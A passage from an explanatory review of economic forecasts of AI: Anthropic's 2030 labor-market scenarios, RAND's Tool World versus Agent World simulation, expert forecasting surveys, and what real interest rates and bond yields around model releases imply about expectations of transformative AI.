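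The economists attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, and none of them includes AGI. Even in the extreme scenario, AI can do or help with only about 80 percent of cognitive work by 2030, and no physical work. The paper's model is conditional on an assumed path of AI capability, so it gives no arrival date for AGI.

### Seven assumptions

Each scenario combines five assumptions about AI with two about how easily displaced workers find new jobs:

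| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected: share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: how often people actually use AI for that work | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task: rise in productivity where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation: share of AI use in which AI does the work alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
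| New tasks for people per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount: how effective a job search is in an unfamiliar kind of occupation | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Posting speed: share of missing positions that growing occupations advertise each month | – | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The first three rows give values for the start of 2030, and the values in the other four stay constant within each scenario. Multiplying "tasks affected" by "diffusion" gives the share of the economy's work that people do with AI or leave to it. This share is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent in 2030, depending on the scenario.

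Some of these numbers are based on data. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use the AI model Claude at work. The 10 percent is a judgment informed by Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, mostly for a few tasks. The modest scenario's automation share matches the share of Claude's chat conversations that look like full delegation, which is about half. The ratio of 0.5 new tasks per automated task resembles US experience between 1987 and 2017. The economists acknowledge that the values for 2030 are still assumptions.

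The scenarios also bundle assumptions that could vary independently, such as how fast AI improves and whether it mostly assists workers or replaces them. Growing occupations advertise jobs fastest in the extreme scenario, which should offset some of the effect of the other assumptions, but unemployment still rises.

### Production and the supply of capital

The economy produces output from tasks, with the same type of production function as Korinek and Suh and the same elasticity of substitution, ½. Firms can use AI for some instances of a task and not others. A law firm, for example, might use it for one contract review in three. AI can either assist a worker, who then gets more done, or automate the work, in which case capital does it and the pay that went to a worker goes to the owners of capital.

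To a first approximation, the gain in productivity across the economy is:

productivity gain = labor share × tasks affected × diffusion × gain per task

In the substantial scenario, the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57 (a 57 percent improvement). GDP rises by much more, 8.3 percent, because automated work needs machines, which leads people to build 14 percent more capital than they would without AI. This additional capital accounts for well over half of the extra GDP.

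How workers fare depends on how readily people supply it. Wages and the price of using capital must together absorb the whole productivity gain:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital = productivity gain

If investors will supply any amount of capital at today's return, the price of capital doesn't change and the entire gain goes to wages. If capital is slow to arrive, its price rises, and each 1 percent rise leaves wages two thirds of a percent lower than they would otherwise be. The economists assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its price. This is half the response in a study of long-run wealth, because five years is a short time to accumulate savings. They still lean toward a high value because companies can finance data centers worldwide and build them in a year or two.

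In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI if the response of the capital supply is 3 percent, 30 percent higher if the supply is unlimited, and 9 percent lower if the response is only 1 percent. AI is equally capable in all these cases, so knowing exactly how good AI will be in 2030 would not be enough to predict whether it will raise or lower the average wage.

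One variation separates assumptions that the scenarios bundle together. The economists keep AI's capabilities and use at their values in the substantial scenario but set automation, new tasks and the search discount to their values in the extreme scenario, with a capital response of 1 percent. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

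### Looking for a new job

The model divides occupations into two groups. The cognitive group consists of management, professional, sales and office jobs, which account for 62 percent of employment. The other group contains all remaining jobs, from electricians to cooks. AI takes over tasks only in the cognitive group. As it does, firms want fewer cognitive workers, and demand rises for the other workers because their work is still necessary and becomes relatively scarce.

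If pay adjusted immediately, wages for cognitive work would fall until firms wanted to keep nearly everyone. In the model, wages move only halfway to that level each year, so firms employ fewer people in the meantime. They first stop replacing workers who quit, then lay people off if that isn't enough.

People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in both groups of occupations, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. The search discount represents this difficulty. In US data for 2010–2019, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job moved to the other group, and 11 percent of those from the other group moved in the opposite direction. From these figures the economists calculate that searching in the unfamiliar group is 17 percent as effective as searching in one's own. They lower this to 8 and 4 percent in the more severe scenarios, partly because many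 people would be making the same switch at once. Unemployment rises by the fall in cognitive employment minus the rise in employment in the other occupations.

How fast wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers are hurt mainly by lower pay or by unemployment. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive pay is 42 percent lower than without AI and cognitive unemployment is 2.6 percent. With very rigid wages, which take seven years to adjust halfway, cognitive pay is 2.8 percent higher than without AI and cognitive unemployment is 24 percent. The economists acknowledge that research offers no agreed value for the speed of adjustment, so the scenario's unemployment rate is much less certain than the finding that cognitive workers lose.

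### The three scenarios in 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
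| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI. Cognitive occupations lose 31 percent of their pay, and other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Owners of capital receive 81 percent more. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, which the economists compare to the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

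Outside economists object most to the growth rate of 15.4 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. The extreme scenario reaches that rate in its final year, since its 15.4 percent is a logarithmic growth rate, equivalent to annual growth of 16.6 percent.

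According to Nolan, Moll thinks explosive growth would require automation to spread much faster than in the past, people to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, enough demand for all the new output, no major cyber incidents that destroy trust, and AI that improves itself. The scenario doesn't address this objection, because it assumes fast diffusion and its model has no demand shortages or cyber incidents.

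### What the model leaves out

The scenarios leave out robotics, and this omission has the largest effect on who gains. Pay for electricians and cooks rises by a third because AI can't do their work but makes the things that complement it more plentiful. If robots could do the work, pay in these jobs might behave more like pay in cognitive jobs. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

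They also don't model saving decisions. The capital stock follows the fixed rule described above, whereas households in Korinek and Suh's model choose how much to save. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so investors might demand a higher return. The economists expect that including this link could substantially raise the return to capital, and they plan to add it.

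The model has only one kind of capital, so it has no separate stock of compute. A shortage of AI chips can't slow diffusion unless the user enters a lower number for it. Higher profits from AI don't lead anyone to train a better AI model either.

Research has a weak effect. Its share of GDP follows a fixed path, so when AI makes the economy 32 percent larger, research gets 32 percent more money. The yearly growth of ideas rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. New ideas make all workers more productive but don't enable AI to do more tasks, which rules out the explosive growth that other models derive from automated research. The economists call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

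Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, describes the extreme scenario as probably requiring AI that improves itself. The model includes the results of self-improvement in its assumed gains per task but leaves out the process that would produce them. It can calculate how such AI would affect wages, but not whether AI will reach that level by 2030.

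The model leaves out some effects that could make the outcomes worse. Workers who lose their jobs don't cut their spending, so unemployment never sets off a recession. Displaced workers who find a job in the other group earn its full wage at once, although people who change occupation often take a large pay cut. Anthropic also lists reviewers' doubts as open questions. Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario already understates what the data show.

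### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the economists surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling firm Morning Consult. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

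By 2030, 52 percent expect AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39 percent expect a Nobel-level discovery. Another 40 percent say AI will never make one. The economists translated the answers into the model's inputs:

| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 44% | Between substantial and extreme |
| Diffusion | 40% | Substantial |
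| Gain per task | 55% | Substantial |
| Automation | 47% | Modest |
| Search discount | 6.4% | Between substantial and extreme |

Running the model on each person's answers gave a median result of GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost exactly matching the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. According to Anthropic, about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

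The 8.6 percent figure is calculated from Americans' expectations about AI, and the respondents were not asked about GDP. It uses only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. (Others were asked the same questions about 2027.) The figure also depends on how the answers are converted into a share of cognitive work. Someone who expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks counts as expecting it to manage 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers were asked what share of their own working hours AI could handle by 2030, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that answer would put the tasks affected at about 17 percent of all work, below even the modest scenario.

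### Why early data fit more than one scenario

Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. The economists partly built this in, because they drew the curves for tasks affected and diffusion through the same point in mid-2026. The curves give the following shares of the economy's work that involve AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
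| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, the modest and substantial scenarios are 0.4 percentage points apart. Nobody can measure AI use that precisely. If people had used AI for 13 percent of the affected work in mid-2026, rather than the assumed 10 percent, the starting point alone would be off by 0.4 points.

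So far AI has had little visible effect on the US labor market as a whole, even though its use has grown quickly. According to the economists, AI's effects may be small and stay small, or the country may be at the very beginning of the extreme scenario. The lack of a visible effect is about as likely in either case, so it should hardly change anyone's view of which is happening. A forecaster who considered small effects three times as likely as the extreme scenario before seeing the unemployment figures should still consider them about three times as likely afterwards.

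A weak market for new hires would show up before layoffs, which would be a particularly poor early signal. In normal times, about 0.6 percent of cognitive workers in the model leave their jobs each month. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years, or about 0.1 percent a month, and firms can make that reduction by not replacing everyone who leaves.

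The scenarios' assumptions about AI diverge earlier than their unemployment rates. By the start of 2028, AI can do or help with 16 percent of all work in the modest scenario and 29 percent in the extreme one, and people use it for 14 and 25 percent of that work, respectively. The economy's path should therefore show up first in how often workers use AI for a given task, how much time it saves them and how much of the work it does alone.

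The available adoption figures don't quite measure diffusion as the model defines it. Nolan cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 percent, and concludes that the evidence points to slow change. But Ramp counts a firm as an adopter whether it uses AI for one percent of its work or for half, so diffusion in the model could double without any more firms paying for AI.

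Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the US labor share fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the model starts from a conventional 60 percent. The two figures can't come from the same measure, so 53 percent doesn't mean that the economy has already passed the 56 percent in the substantial scenario. Only a change over time in a single measure would be informative, and the US labor share was falling long before AI.

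Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, diffusion and productivity are rising. The economists also warn that other shocks could hide the early signals. For example, a recession in 2027 would raise unemployment in every scenario and could easily be mistaken for the start of the extreme one.

### Tools and agents up to 2045

A longer projection has to deal with uncertainty about the kind of AI as well as its speed. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, compares two extremes. In "Tool World", AI only helps human researchers, who become 10 to 90 percent more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in any job, including research, which amounts to AGI:

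effective labor = human workers + productivity of an agent × number of agents

The number of agents depends on compute:

number of agents = agents per unit of compute × stock of compute

Sytsma's simulation starts in 2025 with AI agents that are at least as productive as people, although there may be very few of them. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year on compute, whose price falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor. Between 2026 and 2030, agents also begin to help build more agents, so their number rises faster than the stock of compute. Sytsma calls this takeoff.

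Since nobody knows most of these values, Sytsma uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws each uncertain value at random from a chosen range, runs the model, and repeats this 1,000 times. The average results are:

| World | Average growth a year, 2025–2045 | Median growth a year | Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
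| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large. A few runs with enormous growth pull up this average. At the median growth rates, Agent World ends up only about 1.7 times as large. In 2 percent of runs, its agents are so few and inefficient that it grows slightly more slowly than Tool World.

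Part of the gap follows from the definitions. As Sytsma notes, human population growth limits Tool World by construction. In that scenario, tools also don't help anyone outside research, so an accountant with excellent AI software gets no more done. That is probably why two decades of AI tools add only 3 percent to GDP, while Anthropic's modest scenario adds half as much by 2030.

The number of agents that a unit of compute can support explains more of the variation in the growth gap than any other value. Spending on compute and the productivity of AI researchers also matter a lot, while the remaining values, including the takeoff year, matter much less. This ranking depends on the range allowed for each value as well as on the economics. Agents per unit of compute can vary a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01, but the takeoff year can vary by only four years. If takeoff could come as late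 as 2044, its date would surely matter more.

Sytsma estimates the value of an earlier takeoff at a median of 60 percent of one year's GDP for each year gained. But the calculation shifts the economy's whole path a year earlier, including growth that has nothing to do with AI. For an economy with steady growth of 2 percent a year, the same method gives about 20 percent of GDP, so about a third of the estimate may be ordinary growth.

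How often a result appears depends on the ranges of values used, so Agent World falling behind in 2 percent of runs doesn't mean there is a 2 percent chance of this happening. Sytsma grades the values from well established to "pure speculation", and puts the takeoff year in the last category. The report also assumes that an agent is never less productive than a person, while conceding that existing AI may be. Lowering that limit would make slow growth more common.

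The simulation assumes that Agent World will exist, that its agents are safe, and that workers change jobs without difficulty. None of the 1,000 runs estimates how likely Agent World is, so a forecaster has to supply that probability. Someone who gives Agent World a 30 percent chance and Tool World 70 percent, and accepts the simulation's ranges, would expect average growth of 0.3 × 5.8 + 0.7 × 2.0, or about 3.1 percent a year. With a 60 percent chance of Agent World, expected growth would be about 4.3 percent.

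## Expert forecasts and market prices

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an AI scenario by asking experts or by studying the prices of assets that pay out decades from now. In a survey that ended in February 2026, economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14 percent, and their median forecasts imply that such progress would add about one percentage point to US growth. Investors don't seem to expect explosive growth soon either, since real interest rates are within their historical range. But economists disagree about whether the prospect of AGI would raise or lower interest rates, which weakens this evidence.

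### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, analyzed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Unlike Anthropic's survey of US adults, their survey asked directly about growth and employment. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts completed it, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little.

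Respondents first gave overall forecasts that took everything into account. They then gave forecasts for three scenarios, which describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people |
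| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance software engineers | Does years of research in months or days | Help in any home or factory |

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Even the rapid scenario falls short of AGI, because AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly people would put these abilities to use.

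On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 12.6 percent and the public at 18.1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, gives the combined probability of moderate and rapid progress for each group. In the other columns below, the first number is the median overall forecast and the second is the median forecast for the rapid scenario:

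| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Labor force, 2030 | Labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.3% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
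| Public | 59% | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

Economists expect both significant AI progress and ordinary growth. Their median forecast for 2025–2029 is 2.0 percent growth if AI progress is slow and only 2.6 percent if it is moderate, so weighting all three progress scenarios by their probabilities gives about 2.5 percent.

The last two columns show the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Economists expect this share to fall, and much of the decline comes from an aging population. But they expect the share in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, or roughly 10 million fewer people in the labor force. They expect most of these people to stop looking for work. They forecast 6 percent unemployment in the rapid scenario, half the level in Anthropic's extreme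 scenario.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

If growth depended heavily on how fast AI advances, learning the right scenario would remove much of a forecaster's uncertainty. Karger and colleagues tested this with the economists' answers. Each economist had given a low, middle and high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of three numbers and worked out what the economist must believe about growth if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled the distributions and divided up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For growth in 2025–2029 they found:

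| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between the rapid scenario and the other two | 5.1% |
| Disagreement between economists about the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |

At face value, knowing the pace of AI progress would reduce forecast uncertainty very little. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast is 1.49 percentage points, and someone who learned which scenario would come true could expect it to fall to about 1.45. If they learned that progress would be rapid, it would rise to 1.98, because economists are much less sure what would happen in that case.

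The 5.1 percent follows from two numbers, the probability p of rapid progress and the amount that rapid progress adds to average growth:

variance between scenarios = p × (1 − p) × (added growth)²

If p is 14 percent and rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, the model gives the reported share. If rapid progress added five points instead, and nothing else changed, the share would be 59 percent. The small share therefore follows from the economists' belief that even very capable AI would have a modest effect on growth, and the date would still matter a great deal to someone who expects a large effect.

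The near horizon also limits what the result can show. The growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the forecast period ends before AI has to reach the level described. The share is about the same for growth in 2045–2049, but by then the scenarios are a poor guide to AI. Progress could be slow until 2030 and still produce AGI by 2040, so knowing the scenario for 2030 is quite different from knowing the arrival date.

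The scenarios are also coarse. The calculation merges slow and moderate progress, so any difference between them counts as uncertainty within a scenario. "Rapid" covers everything from AI that barely meets the description to AI far beyond it, so two economists who seem to disagree about economics may be picturing different levels of AI capability. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is limited, because respondents' written explanations suggest they pictured the scenarios similarly. They also capped growth at 10 percent in the pooled distributions to keep outliers from dominating, which leaves little room for explosive growth.

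The comparison between kinds of disagreement is more reliable. Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mainly about how capable AI will become and largely agree on the economics. In the survey, though, economists' differing probabilities for rapid progress account for only 0.3 percent of the variance in growth forecasts, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1 percent. For forecasts of the size of the labor force in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounts for 40 percent. Cunningham may still be right about the wider debate, since people who expect the most extreme AI were probably rare in this sample.

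### Four percent growth or eighteen

The expert groups' growth forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress center on about 4 percent. Korinek and Suh's model gives 18 percent once machines can do everything. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks, while the model assumes machines that can do all of them. The last few human tasks can hold back the whole economy, so AI that surpasses people at most tasks might produce growth much closer to 4 percent than to 18.

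Adoption explains more of it. Even with rapid progress, economists expect generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. In their written explanations, they point to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mention shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an aging population and social unrest. Their forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be 25 percent larger with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI adds 32 percent to GDP by 2030 without doing any physical work, largely because people adopt it much faster.

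Supporters of the growth models can reply that electricity could not do research or run a business. If AI automates both production and research, the feedback loop between capital and technology could keep raising growth. Slow adoption is also a weaker argument for 2045–2049 than for 2030. A delay postpones an acceleration without making it smaller, so growth of 3.5 percent some fifteen years after AI surpasses people at most tasks requires either an extremely long delay or permanent bottlenecks. The economists may be right about the bottlenecks, but Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have stayed too close to historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

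One superforecaster who took part disagreed strongly with the rest. On the blog Bayesian Investor, this forecaster reports giving rapid progress a 49 percent chance and predicting growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, the economy would be more than 250 times larger after twenty years, whereas growth of 3.5 percent a year would double it.

Opinions about AI can also change without affecting economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate expert panel from February 2026, which gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

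### Working backward from interest rates

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed inferring investors' beliefs about AI from observed real interest rates (rates after inflation), which in effect runs a conditional model in reverse.

They consider "transformative AI", which they define by its effects rather than its abilities. It either raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. In both cases people save less, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate. In the simplest version:

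real interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

As in Korinek and Suh's model, ρ is people's impatience and η measures how unwilling they are to postpone consumption. If ρ is 1 percent and η is one, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth might raise them but extinction would make shares worthless.

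In early 2023, interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded, in the post that became their paper, that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

To test the link between interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because the yields on these bonds measure the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so decades of data contain only a few independent observations. The relation also appeared in surveys of professional forecasters covering up to 89 countries, and when news about patents changed growth expectations.

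All this evidence concerns ordinary changes in growth. In the main survey data, Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although the results mostly held when they included them. Applying the relation to 30 percent growth therefore relies almost entirely on theory.

### What a rate of 2.75 percent rules out

In March 2026 the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He concludes that markets are not confidently predicting 30 percent growth soon, and adds that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect in interest rates.

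Even a substantial chance of explosive growth could be hard to detect. Suppose growth is normally 1 percent, and investors think that it might jump to 30 percent in twenty years. With the values above, a bond that pays $1 in thirty years is worth 55 cents today if growth stays normal and 3 cents if it explodes. Its actual price is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

| Chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in year 20 | 30-year real interest rate |
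|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Interest rates rise slowly at first as the chance of explosive growth increases, because the bond is nearly worthless in the explosive case and so most of its price comes from the normal one. A rate of 2.75 percent is consistent with a chance of slightly more than 20 percent, but also with no chance and steady growth of 1.75 percent. The test is good at ruling out near-certainty among investors, but it can't distinguish a 20 percent chance from none.

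Interest rates on shorter loans are more sensitive to early AGI dates. A 10 percent chance that growth explodes in five years would raise the ten-year rate by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points for the 30-year rate in the example above.

Investors might also agree with the economists in the survey. If investors were certain of rapid AI progress but expected it to add only one percentage point to growth, real rates would rise by about one point with η at one, or two points with η at two. Rates could then look ordinary even if investors expected AI to surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Interest rates reflect expected consumption, so inferring a date for AGI from them requires already knowing what AGI would do to consumption.

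### Whether interest rates would rise at all

The argument assumes that AGI would make an extra dollar less valuable in the future. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues themselves discuss cases in which growth leaves rates unchanged. An extra dollar could stay just as valuable as people get richer if AI brings new goods they badly want, or if they care mostly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Neither exception applies to the prospect of extinction, which raises interest rates in all the models Chow and colleagues examine.

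Uncertain incomes could even push interest rates down. Suppose a worker has a 95 percent chance of becoming ten times richer and a 5 percent chance of being left with a twentieth of today's consumption. With η at one, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much as today in the good case and twenty times as much in the bad case. The average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1. A saved dollar is therefore worth more than a dollar today, and the worker wants to save more, despite expecting to be over nine times richer on average. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is the kind of event that people might save for.

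The interest rate therefore depends on who buys the bonds. In a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AGI shifts wealth toward people who own shares and other risky assets. People who buy safe bonds may gain nothing from this or lose labor income, and their demand for safety sets the interest rate. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent in the baseline while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent.

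A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had found the opposite. In that model, households compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16 percent. Even an investor who was sure of the arrival date could not predict whether rates would rise or fall without knowing which model was right.

Interest rates can also rise for reasons that provide little evidence about AGI. Halperin thinks AI companies' borrowing is probably pushing up rates already, and mentions that Meta borrowed about $27 billion through a single bond issue. But he attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

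### Bond yields around model releases

Researchers can partly rule out other causes by looking at short periods around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how yields on US government bonds (the interest rates buyers earn) changed around the release of major AI models. The original study covered 15 release dates from five companies, according to MIT Sloan. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted this as a decline in expected consumption growth.

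A July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The decline began before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access, and lasted about six weeks afterwards.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad using forecasts from Metaculus, a site where people predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17.

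To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For the 17 good-news releases, with 15 trading days on either side, random dates produced a movement at least that large less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.007). A different test, which shifts the whole series of yields in time, gave a p-value of 0.03. With 30 trading days on either side, the two p-values were 0.04 and 0.12, so the evidence is weaker over the longer period.

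The finding conflicts with the simple interest-rate argument that good news about AI should raise yields. If Andrews and Farboodi's simple model is right, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. They consider these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. A change in the risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its risk shouldn't affect their relative price, but that price changed too.

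Other explanations, such as Maresca's shift in wealth, allow growth expectations to rise while yields fall. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save a large share of their gains, partly in safe bonds. Good news about AI might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this idea because the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved.

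None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise when the news was bad. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones. But that probability was above 95 percent by late 2023, so the comparison depends almost entirely on a few early releases.

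It is also hard to be sure that AI caused the declines. The windows around the 30 release dates, with 30 trading days on either side, total 1,830 days, but the whole period contains only about 800. The average day therefore falls in more than two windows, and the calculation has to assume that the effects of different releases add up. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which gave investors a separate reason to buy safe bonds. The result holds when any single date is dropped, and when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises and market volatility, but it is no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or triples of dates are dropped. The share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips for many AI models, showed no consistent response to the same releases, though one might expect it to be especially sensitive to news about AI.

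Thirty declines of about 0.1 percentage points add up to 3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that long-term real rates were at their highest in two decades by March 2026. Either something else pushed rates up by even more, the declines faded after six weeks, or the estimates are too large. Björkegren (2025) offers a partial answer in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Long-term yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the total effect of AI releases on yields may be much smaller than 3 points.

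## Davidson's simulation of spending, research and automation

Surveys and bond prices can show when people expect AGI, but they don't explain what would bring it about. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate the date from computing power and its price, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra assumed spending, hardware and algorithms would follow fixed growth paths. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, all three depend on earlier events, including how much work AI has already taken over. With the same beliefs about how much compute AGI needs, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

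Davidson's simulation derives the date of AGI from the assumption that people spend more once AI can do a certain share of work. It doesn't explain why they invest.

### Cotra's method

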